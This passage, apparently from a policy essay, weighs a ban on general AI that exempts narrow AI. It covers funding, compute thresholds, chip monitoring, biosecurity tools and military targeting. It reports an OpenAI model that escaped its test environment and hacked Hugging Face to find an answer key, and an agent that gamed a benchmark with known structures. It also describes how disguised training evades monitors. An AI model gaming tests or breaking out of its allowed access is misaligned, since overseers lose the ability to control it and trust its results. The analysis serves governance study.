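The planned medical model comes closest to Suleyman's 2025 proposal. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, says the model is "purpose-built for healthcare", unlike general-purpose models. It will combine the clinic's expertise and patient data with what Suleyman calls Microsoft's "foundational AI capabilities". If that means starting from one of Microsoft's general-purpose models, Relins and Birks would classify the result as general. Microsoft has kept the medical aim and published an article called *Building Medical Superintelligence* in October 2026.

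In the same month, Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 was better than the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026). He said Microsoft had used a quarter as much computing power to train it. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 80 billion of them at a time, according to *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

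*Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes the strategy of Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team. The company will build its own frontier models and tune them for particular industries, aiming to become self-sufficient in the long term. The specialised products come after the general-purpose model.

Microsoft's attitude to autonomy has also changed, at least in emphasis. In June, Suleyman still wrote that the company's systems "must remain tools" under human oversight. In November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promoted models priced so that customers could run agents around the clock. People can oversee an agent that works all night, but they are unlikely to approve each step.

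Suleyman never promised to avoid general-purpose models, so he hasn't broken his word. He had already written in 2025 that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that overcoming this would take coordination between companies and governments. Microsoft can't coordinate them alone, and its stake in OpenAI, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) says may be worth more than $100 billion, gives it another reason to want general AI to succeed. Still, Microsoft builds general systems even though its AI chief publicly prefers specialised ones, so encouraging narrow AI seems unlikely on its own to stop competitors from building general systems too.

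### Money, chips and researchers

People who call narrow AI a distraction can mean opposite things. Some hope it will distract companies from AGI by using up money, chips and researchers. Others fear it will distract the public and politicians from a ban.

Funding for general and narrow AI is very uneven. On 31 March 2025, OpenAI announced that it was raising $40 billion, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, announced that it had raised $600 million. These figures are what investors agreed to put into the two companies, not what was spent on general or narrow AI, since Isomorphic also has to pay for chemistry and OpenAI also has to pay to run ChatGPT. Even so, if all of Isomorphic's money had come out of OpenAI's round, that round would have shrunk by only 1.5%. Investors can also fund both, as Thrive Capital did when it led Isomorphic's round after leading one for OpenAI the previous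 October.

Investment totals for a whole industry can also be misleading. An analyst adding up investment in "health AI" may treat a company that sells a fine-tuned general-purpose model the same as one that trains its own image classifier, even though part of the first company's money may go directly to a developer of general AI.

The same imbalance exists in chip use. Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had trained a fairly economical language model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for models like Grok. If a thousand groups working on narrow AI each used 16 H100s, the MIRI draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips, they would need 16,000 in total, slightly more than Microsoft used for that one model.

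The supply of computing power is also growing. In June 2026, Suleyman predicted that the computing power used to train leading models would increase another thousandfold in three years. He has an interest in making that growth sound inevitable, but if he is even partly right, narrow projects will not create a shortage for general ones. Large narrow projects might use noticeably more chips, but nobody has much reason to train a protein model on 100,000 chips without enough measurements for it to learn from.

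Researchers are scarcer than chips, so moving them might have more effect. Suppose 10,000 people work on better algorithms for general AI, which is within the range that Scher and colleagues give, and 1,000 of them leave to work on narrow systems. If discovery rises with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, its rate would fall to:

√(9,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.95

If a thousand researchers, a tenth of those working on general AI, moved to narrow AI, the search for better general AI algorithms would slow by only about 5%. The slowdown would be smaller if AI systems did part of the research, and smaller again if the thousand discovered anything useful for general AI in their new jobs.

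Researchers can also move from narrow AI to general AI. Axios reported that Karén Simonyan, Microsoft AI's chief scientist, would shift his focus to superintelligence. He had earlier co-written the first AlphaFold paper at DeepMind. Narrow projects can train people whom general AI companies later hire, and those companies can usually pay more.

Narrow AI therefore draws few resources away from general AI at present. A government could change this by spending tens of billions of dollars on specialised systems and hiring thousands of leading researchers. But if the supply of chips and trained people grew to meet that demand, general AI might eventually benefit too.

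### Who benefits from narrow successes

Successful narrow systems can also improve the reputation of companies that are trying to build AGI. AlphaFold won Hassabis a Nobel Prize, and it gives Google DeepMind an example of what AI can do for medicine. Suleyman used Microsoft's diagnostic results similarly when he introduced his superintelligence team. A voter who hears that AI has solved a 50-year-old problem in biology may not ask whether that system was general.

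AlphaFold's success also makes it much easier to argue for a ban, because it is Aguirre's best evidence that people can have important scientific benefits without AGI. Which argument gains more probably depends on who explains it. Companies can present AlphaFold as a step towards AGI, and they usually have larger advertising budgets than campaigners, who can present it as evidence that AGI isn't needed.

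Supporters of a ban can reduce this problem by choosing precise examples. Microsoft's diagnostic system is a poor example of what narrow AI can do, because it depends on general-purpose models. AlphaFold and GenCast are much better. A campaign that praised "medical AI" without making this distinction would promote some of the models it wanted to prohibit.

### Whether it helps or hurts a campaign for a ban

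Promoting narrow AI could weaken a campaign for a ban by giving politicians something easier to do. Funding a research institute for medical AI is popular and draws little opposition, whereas a ban on superintelligence would anger some of the world's richest companies. A legislator who had voted for the institute could claim to support safe AI and avoid a vote on the ban. Companies could also point to the institute as proof that a ban was unnecessary.

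But a campaign that offers only a ban has to ask people to give up possible cures. The Future of Life Institute tried to address this in its 2025 release by offering controllable tools as an alternative to superintelligence. Marcus's reaction is mildly encouraging for that approach, since he opposed the Sanders and Casar bill but liked Aguirre's wording, which protects narrow tools. But his main objections to the bill were about other things, so the protection for tools may have mattered little to him.

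A poll could test whether promising better narrow AI raises or lowers support for a ban by comparing people who heard the promise with people who didn't. The institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% wanted superintelligence to wait, didn't make that comparison.

A better survey would randomly divide people into two groups. It would ask one group whether they supported a ban on superintelligence, and the other whether they supported the same ban together with public money for specialised medical AI. If support was much higher in the second group, the promise of funding would have made the ban easier to accept. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 64%, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points, so only a larger difference would be convincing.

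The survey could also test whether promoting narrow AI reduces support for a ban. A third group could first read that the government had already adopted a new programme for narrow AI, and then say whether a ban was still necessary. If support for a ban was lower in this group than in the first, campaigners would have reason to insist on passing both measures together. But the survey would only measure opinion, and even if the public favoured both measures, a legislator might vote for the narrow AI programme, which is easier to support, and let the ban stall in committee.

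### Funding, procurement, liability and taxes

Governments can do more than encourage developers. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre suggests an "Apollo project" for controllable AI to replace any national race to build AGI. It would invest public money in using AI for science. It would also develop security features for AI chips, methods for proving that a program has certain properties, and more secure software.

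Only the investment in science would directly pay for the kinds of narrow systems that might replace AGI. The chip features would help governments enforce limits on computation, so Aguirre's spending plan is partly preparation for his prohibition. He also expects companies to move resources into smaller, more specialised systems because the limits would stop them from building larger ones, so in his plan this shift depends on the limits rather than replacing them.

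Public money would probably do the most good if it paid for data like the published protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. A company may not want to pay for measurements that its competitors can also use, but a government can fund them. Developers of general-purpose AI could train on published data too, but a table of protein measurements should help a specialised model more than a chatbot.

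Procurement lets a government choose between products without telling developers what they may build. Under Relins and Birks's rule, a police force would have to look for a viable narrow tool before buying access to a chatbot. This would create customers for narrow systems, particularly if health services and schools adopted similar rules. But a general-purpose developer could easily survive losing these customers, because it could still sell to everyone else. The rule would also fail if agencies accepted a chatbot with a specialised name, which is why Relins and Birks check the underlying model.

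Liability could favour narrow AI even without Aguirre's special rules for dangerous systems. If a supplier can show that its image classifier misses 2% of tumours, an insurer can estimate the likely claims. Estimating them is much harder for a general-purpose agent that does whatever hospital staff ask. The agent's supplier might pay a higher premium, and some hospitals would choose the classifier. Liability would still do little to prevent a catastrophe.

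Taxes could change companies' decisions more directly, although Aguirre mentions them mainly as a way to share wealth. He suggests that governments invest part of the revenue from taxing AI companies in a fund that owns shares in those companies and pays dividends to the public. The fund would give more people an income from AI, but it wouldn't make companies build different kinds of AI. If the dividends were large, voters might want general AI to grow faster.

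A tax aimed at general-purpose models could make narrow ones more competitive, but it might have to be very large. Suppose a general-purpose model costs G to develop and serves n kinds of work, while a narrow system for one kind of work costs N. If both do the job equally well and nothing else differs, the tax rate that makes their costs equal is:

t = nN / G − 1

If a general-purpose model costs $1 billion and serves a thousand kinds of work, each kind has to cover $1 million of that cost. If a narrow system for one kind of work costs $5 million, the tax on the general model would have to be 400%, or $4 billion, to make it as expensive for each kind of work. The government could instead pay $4 million towards each narrow system, but doing this for all thousand kinds of work would also cost $4 billion.

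A subsidy for narrow AI would make narrow systems cheaper but leave a general-purpose developer free to continue, perhaps with fewer customers. A heavy tax on general models would make the developer's next model far more expensive, so the developer might train a smaller one or move to another country. People who only want more variety in research could reasonably prefer the subsidy. Those who fear general AI would need something closer to the tax, but the government would then have to decide which models count as general, just as it would under a ban.

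## Whether the line can be enforced

A company that trains protein models needs much the same things as one that trains chatbots. Both use Nvidia or Google chips in large data centres, hire engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, and usually build on the transformer. A ban that exempted narrow AI would leave all of this in place, so anyone who wanted to build general AI could start from a lawful project.

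The exemption also makes inspection harder. If a treaty banned all training, inspectors would only have to tell whether a chip was training a model or running one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that if some training is lawful, such as small runs or runs in narrow, safe domains, inspectors have to verify that the chips are running only approved work.

### The thresholds and real models

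Barnett also helped write the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The table applies the treaty's two thresholds, 10²² FLOP for approval and 10²⁴ for prohibition, to seven existing models, as if their developers were training them from scratch under the treaty. The last column shows how long each training run would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities.

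| Model | What it does | Training computation (FLOP) | Under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts protein structures | 3 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | 5 days |
| GAIA-1 | Generates driving video | 1.7 × 10²² | Needs approval | 1 month |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | General-purpose language model | 7 × 10²³ | Needs approval | 3.5 years |
| ESM3 | Designs proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden without an exemption | 5 years |
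| Evo 2 | Reads and writes DNA sequences | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden without an exemption | 11 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General-purpose language model | 3 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | 15 years |
| MAI-Base-2 | General-purpose base model | About 7 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | 35 years |

Scher and colleagues give the figure for DeepSeek-V3, and the developers of ESM3 published their own. The estimates for AlphaFold 2 and GAIA-1 are the chip time their developers reported, multiplied by 40% of the chips' peak speed. The rest use the rule from the discussion of spillover, 6 × N × D, where N counts only the weights a model uses at one time. For example, Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure for MAI-Base-2 assumes that Microsoft used as much text as DeepSeek did for V3.

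The two largest biological models are over the ceiling, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, a capable general-purpose model that Alibaba released in 2025, is under it. It writes code and solves competition mathematics. Training it took less computation than training ESM3, which works only with proteins. Alibaba trained it partly on the outputs of larger models, and the draft would leave such larger models in use.

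Moving the ceiling would not fix this. A ceiling high enough for Evo 2 would admit general-purpose models three times the size of Alibaba's. If algorithms keep improving at the usual rate, developers could also match DeepSeek-V3 with 10²⁴ FLOP after about a year.

The draft therefore relies on people to judge the cases that the thresholds misclassify. A run between the two thresholds needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility. They could refuse to approve another model like Qwen, or pause the run if the half-trained model showed worrying abilities. A successor to Evo 2 would need an exemption from the head of the treaty's technical body, and either government could veto that exemption. The draft names self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates for exemptions.

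GAIA-1, a model from the British company Wayve, generates video for training and testing driving systems. Companies disclose much less about the systems that steer their cars, so some of those may be far larger than GAIA-1.

### What sixteen chips can do

The earlier estimate for an unmonitored cluster assumed that its chips ran at half their peak speed. At a more cautious 40%, 16 H100s perform:

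16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

The chips reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which the chips do twice as fast.

An unmonitored laboratory could therefore train a model the size of AlphaFold 2 in under a week without telling anyone. It could also break the rules, since in a year the same chips could perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times the amount that requires approval. That is about two thirds of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, although better algorithms would now produce a much stronger model.

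Cooperation between laboratories is a bigger worry. Sixty of them together could in principle perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The draft forbids them to link their chips to do this, limits the memory of unmonitored clusters, and restricts research on training across separate sites. Barnett still considers such training one of the main ways someone could build a dangerous model on small clusters. If it became practical, governments might have to lower the limit below 16 chips, which would bring more developers of narrow AI under inspection.

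Electricity use could help governments find small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. That load would be conspicuous in a house, and it would stand out on its own commercial meter because it stays steady day and night. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a comparably steady load.

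Utilities have found electricity users of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at around 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much electricity as 16 H100s. The utility cut the theft by more than 80%.

A site behind the meter of a factory or hospital is much harder to find. Parshall calculates how many inspections the United States would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a secret network. In many scenarios, the number is close to the 30,000 or so workplaces that the country's safety regulator already inspects each year. But a site with 16 H100s is legal under the draft, and an electricity meter can't show whether the site is working on enzymes or on part of a chatbot, so an inspector would still have to look at the work.

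Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the detection of hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail. If dangerous training came to need far less computation, they think governments could still control monitored facilities and newly made chips, but hidden sites would become smaller and harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which it had traced 15.7 million to an owner but only 15% to a particular facility. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so governments could do better, but satellite detection becomes unreliable for facilities with fewer than about 10,000 H100s.

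Narrow AI adds to this problem because many of its developers are small. Every university group with a few chips of its own is another lawful site that inspectors have to rule out.

### Telling narrow training from general training

Inspectors could use five kinds of evidence to tell what a training run is for.

| Evidence | Can it separate narrow from general training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
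| Declared purpose | Only if the declaration is true | Developers can lie or describe a broad model as a narrow product |
| Approved methods | Rarely | Narrow and general models share most methods |
| Code and data | Usually | Exposes secrets, and the chips may run something else |
| Capability tests | Partly | The model must already exist, at least in part |
| Chip activity | Not so far | Researchers have mainly tested whether it reveals training at all |

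Most of the recent research is about chip activity. Training a model involves steps that running it does not, such as updating the weights, and these change how much electricity the chip draws.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that distinguishes training from other work using readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They built it from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. It was 98.2% accurate, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else. When they disguised training in ways the classifier had not seen, its accuracy averaged 92% but fell to 43% in the hardest case. The method also works only if chip owners cannot falsify the readings.

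When violations are rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 jobs and ten of them are forbidden training. At these rates, they would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 306 permitted jobs, so only about one alarm in 32 would be real.

A sensor outside the chip can monitor its work without relying on the owner's readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five seconds of data, a classifier could tell training, running a model, and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

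These classifiers would be very useful to inspectors enforcing a ban on all training. They would be less useful if narrow AI were exempt, because even a perfect classifier would only confirm a protein laboratory's own statement that it was training a model.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that might suit an exemption better. Inspectors record a chip's current while it does its declared work, then watch for current that looks different. On one chip, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

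In principle, a protein laboratory could declare its training and let inspectors record it. But the only permitted activities Kimpson tested were running a model and idling. He did not test whether the method could distinguish protein training from language training, which may look similar if both use transformers of the same size. An operator who corrupts the original recording can also make the monitor miss hidden training without raising an alarm.

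The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in a 10,000-chip facility had the same rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day, so they would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

Measurements of a whole building reveal less. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector that uses readings from a meter outside the chips, but tests it on simulated power data. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. For example, meters built into chips to count their operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

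Code and training data are much better evidence, since a model that learns only from DNA stays narrow. For runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require developers to show inspectors all their code and data before starting. Some of that data could be medical records or trade secrets, so inspectors would work under supervision and could not take copies away.

Mixed data would be harder to judge. A car maker might add internet text to its road data so the system could understand signs and spoken instructions. Inspectors would need a limit on how much text was allowed, and nobody knows what that limit should be.

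Inspectors would also have to confirm that the code they had seen was the code the chips ran. One way is to repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on other chips and compare the results. If the operator has falsified 300 parts of the run and inspectors repeat 1% of all the parts, the chance of missing every false one is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. This would confirm the declared work but would not find extra work running beside it. Measurements of chip activity would help with that.

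Capability tests would show what the model had learned. Under the draft, inspectors could ask for copies of a model while it was still in training. But Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. A test can also miss an ability that a little more training would bring back, as happened with some of the pruned networks described earlier.

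None of these methods is enough alone, but inspectors in a monitored facility could combine them by reading the data, repeating parts of the run, measuring the chips for undeclared work and testing the model at intervals. This would probably work for a system like Evo 2, which has an unusual kind of data and a clear purpose. For a coding model, it would mostly confirm that the developer was training a broad system on broad data, which everyone already knew. Someone would still have to decide whether to allow it.

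### General-purpose models that are already public

Inspectors can stop a training run, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Developers had published the weights of many of them. Barnett puts the weights of the best open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

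The best open models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. In the Putnam tests described earlier, the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved nearly 90% as many problems as the closed GPT-5.5.

Open models also weaken the distinction between monitored and unmonitored laboratories, because a small laboratory could run a leading general-purpose model today that it would need more than a human lifetime to train. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model.

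Scher and colleagues would let people use these models but forbid training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. That limit leaves plenty of room for specialised products. The larger version of MedGemma is built on a model with 27 billion weights, and 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train that model on roughly 600 billion more tokens of text, far more than most medical developers would have.

The limit leaves room for general improvements too. Within a few months of OpenAI announcing its first reasoning model, university researchers had added reasoning to an existing open model for less than $5,000. At $2 an hour for an H100, $5,000 buys 2,500 chip-hours, or about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to require approval under the draft. The restrictions on research might stop somebody from inventing a method like this, but they may not stop a laboratory from repeating a published one, since that is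 hardly research.

A stricter ban could make it illegal to possess these models, as the Sanders and Casar bill would for any model with a forbidden trait. That would remove the models, and the narrow products built on them, from companies and universities that obey the law, but it would not show that every copy was gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, even for a model its developer never released, because ordinary training already leaves many copies on different machines.

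### Banning an outcome

Some campaigners would avoid the technical details by banning any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that such a law could not work, because it has to apply before the harm occurs, when nobody can yet prove the outcome. The essay recommends setting clear thresholds for the steps that come before a dangerous system, as nuclear treaties do, and holding developers strictly liable for crossing them, whether or not they meant any harm.

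This is a fair criticism of a slogan, but the more detailed proposals have partly addressed it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by what it could do, as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction, but they add that the authorities will assume anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build it. A prosecutor would then only have to prove the size of the training run.

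That presumption both helps and hurts developers of narrow AI. They would know the limit in advance and could stay below it. But a company that trained a weather model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without an exemption would legally count as having tried to build superintelligence, even though the model obviously only forecast the weather.

Clear thresholds can also miss what makes something dangerous. The 1994 US assault weapons ban covered particular models, certain features, and magazines that held more than ten rounds. This made the ban enforceable but left some more powerful hunting rifles legal. A limit on training FLOP has the same fault when it allows Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general language model, but forbids ESM3, a protein model. Legislators could add a test of what the model can do, but every such test creates a new ground for legal dispute.

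### Chips and breakout time

A treaty also has to survive a government that decides to break it openly. Breakout time is how long that government would need to build the forbidden system, and so how long other countries would have to stop it. It depends heavily on how many chips the government already has. If n is the number of H100s and C is the computation the system requires, training takes:

time = C / (n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

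A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100s. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. If it required 10²⁸ FLOP, the run would take about eight years on 100,000 H100s, less than ten months on a million, and two weeks on the world's 20.2 million advanced chips if each were as fast as an H100. A government would also need time for research and failed attempts, so these are minimum times for a given set of methods.

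Narrow AI alone would require far fewer than 20 million chips. A thousand H100s could train Evo 2 in about two months, and a hundred developers with a thousand each would need only 100,000. Most of the present stock serves general-purpose models, which need chips every time somebody uses them. A ban that kept narrow AI but ended the use of general-purpose models could therefore allow a much longer breakout time than the draft by Scher and colleagues would, but people would lose everything they now use those models for.

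Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the benefits of existing AI justified keeping the chips, despite the shorter warning, provided that the chips stayed in monitored facilities where other countries could disable them. Their draft also allows a limit on how many chips the world makes each year.

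Barnett worries in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose this choice before they decide whether they want it. Chips are spreading to more owners, and researchers keep publishing better ways to train models across separate sites. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁴ after little more than a year, compared with about four years at the slowest rate. A model that could automate AI research would be even harder to contain, since developers might need 10,000 or more chips to train it but only a few to run it.

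He thinks several of these changes would be almost impossible to reverse, and that nobody could be sure of recognising the last moment to act. He therefore wants governments to prepare now by tracking chips, keeping the number of chip producers small and developing ways to monitor chip use. These steps wouldn't stop anyone from building general AI, so even people who oppose a ban could support them as insurance.

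One of his suggestions would affect narrow AI directly. He would limit small buyers' purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. A university group training an enzyme model might hardly notice. A hospital that keeps its scans on its own computers for privacy would have more reason to object, although it could still use the small, cheap chips that are enough to run most trained classifiers.

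### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for allowing peaceful use of a technology while forbidding a dangerous one. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and in return could use nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance by monitoring more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals.

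The nuclear arrangement shows that governments will accept intrusive inspection in exchange for a useful technology. It works partly because inspectors can take a sample of uranium and measure its enrichment, which is about 3–5% for most power reactors and usually around 90% for weapons. No equivalent measurement exists for how general an AI model is, and the amount of computation used to train it is a much poorer guide.

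Uranium is also hard to copy. If some goes missing, a careful inventory should reveal it, but someone can copy a model's weights and leave the originals untouched.

Scher adds that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most AI, and that people already regard nuclear weapons as dangerous. More powerful AI is usually both more useful and more dangerous, so companies have a strong commercial reason to approach any limit a treaty sets. An electricity company, by contrast, gains nothing from enriching its uranium to 90%. This difference matters less for narrow AI than for general AI, because a protein model can get better without improving at anything else.

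Peaceful nuclear programmes have still helped countries build weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, and North Korea joined but later withdrew. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states well below what it would have been. The world has lived with these four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues doubt that it could live with even one country building superintelligence.

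## What narrow AI adds to danger and to protection under a ban

Even a perfectly enforced ban on general AI would leave dangerous AI in use. Supporters of a ban mostly fear losing control of a system that pursues a goal its makers never intended and resists their attempts to stop it. Narrow systems are unlikely to do this, but they can fail, be misused, or give a government or company too much power. Some narrow systems could also make a ban easier to keep.

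### Loss of control and ordinary accidents

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discusses an OpenAI model that cheated on a test. It used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answer key. To do this, the model had to work out where the answers might be and how to get in. A chess program might exploit a bug in its own game, but it has no information about other companies' servers.

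Narrow systems fail in more ordinary ways. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept relabeling her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her movement, so it never correctly predicted her path.

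Uber suspended its tests, and the software did nothing to prevent this. A bad update to a narrow system could do far more damage if it reached a million cars overnight, but engineers who noticed the problem could withdraw the update. Product safety law and liability suit this kind of danger better than a ban.

### Biological design tools

Misuse is a bigger problem, especially in biology, because models that help design medicines can also help design something harmful. The *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes how the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools. They rated 13 "red", their highest level of concern, and 15 "amber", meaning they needed a closer look.

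Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports no correlation between how much a tool could help with misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers were apparently not keeping the riskier tools more private.

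These ratings do not show that the tools enable anyone to make a weapon. Designs often fail in the laboratory, and an attacker would still need materials and practical skill. The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that biological models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Steph Guerra, who led a 2026 RAND study, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI in biology was advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

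A limit on training computation would miss many of these tools. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights on about 315 billion tokens. By the 6 × weights × tokens rule, training the largest took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone train such a model without approval.

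Maiwald and colleagues tested whether developers could make these models safer by leaving viral proteins out of the training data. As the ordinary models grew, their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale. The filtered models improved by only 0.071, but they gained as much as the ordinary ones on other proteins. Filtering blocked nearly two thirds of the gain on viruses, whereas Moonshot's filtering blocked only about a sixth of its new model's gain in hacking. The two measures are not directly comparable, but removing a subject may be easier when the model is narrow.

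Unfortunately, further training on the missing proteins undid the protection, restoring the lost performance for about $80 of computing time or less. Somebody would still need the missing data, which is an argument for Guerra's proposal to keep most biological data open but limit the riskiest datasets to legitimate scientists. She also wants large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases.

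### General-purpose models that build narrow tools

Restricting access to a specialised tool is less useful if a general-purpose model can rebuild it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could do this. Each agent got the training data, a description of the tool, one fairly modest chip and 12 hours, with no internet access.

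All four agents' versions of a commercial program for designing molecules scored close to or above the original. On ProteinMPNN, which finds amino acid sequences to fit a given protein shape, Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 112.5% of the original's score. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, reached 97.7%. None of the agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores on it, but only by returning known structures instead of training a model to generate new ones.

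An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested only selected functions, and an agent could score higher than the original on one measure without making a better tool. They also found some evidence that the agents had memorized published code. Even so, the results weaken the case for relying on secrecy to control narrow AI while capable coding agents are widely available.

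General-purpose models can also help people use the tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents could choose suitable tools, prepare the inputs and interpret the results for someone without the usual training. The forum's members build such agents, so this warning goes against their commercial interests. The paper adds that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may bypass them.

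Experts disagree about whether specialised AI tools or general-purpose models pose the greater biological danger. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the specialised tools may be more dangerous than chatbots and probably need their own rules. If the greatest danger comes from combining the two, a ban that also removed existing general-purpose models would help considerably, but a ban on new ones alone would leave both kinds of AI available.

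Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help under either kind of ban. A DNA manufacturer can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. It doesn't need to know whether the customer designed the sequence with AI. The Frontier Model Forum says upgraded screening has caught some AI-altered sequences, though developers will have to keep updating it. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also recommends monitoring for outbreaks and better ways to trace their source.

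### Choosing military targets

A targeting system can be narrow and cheap to train and still be very dangerous. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to rate people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. They said officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, even though an internal check had found errors in around 10% of cases.

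If that rate applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helped analysts cross-check information. Most proposed bans on general AI would allow a classifier like the one +972 described.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty forbidding autonomous weapons designed to attack people. Such a treaty might not cover Lavender, because an officer approved each target. A useful rule would also have to define a proper review, specify how much time and evidence it requires, and assign responsibility for mistakes. The rule should also apply to general-purpose models that select targets.

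### Hacking

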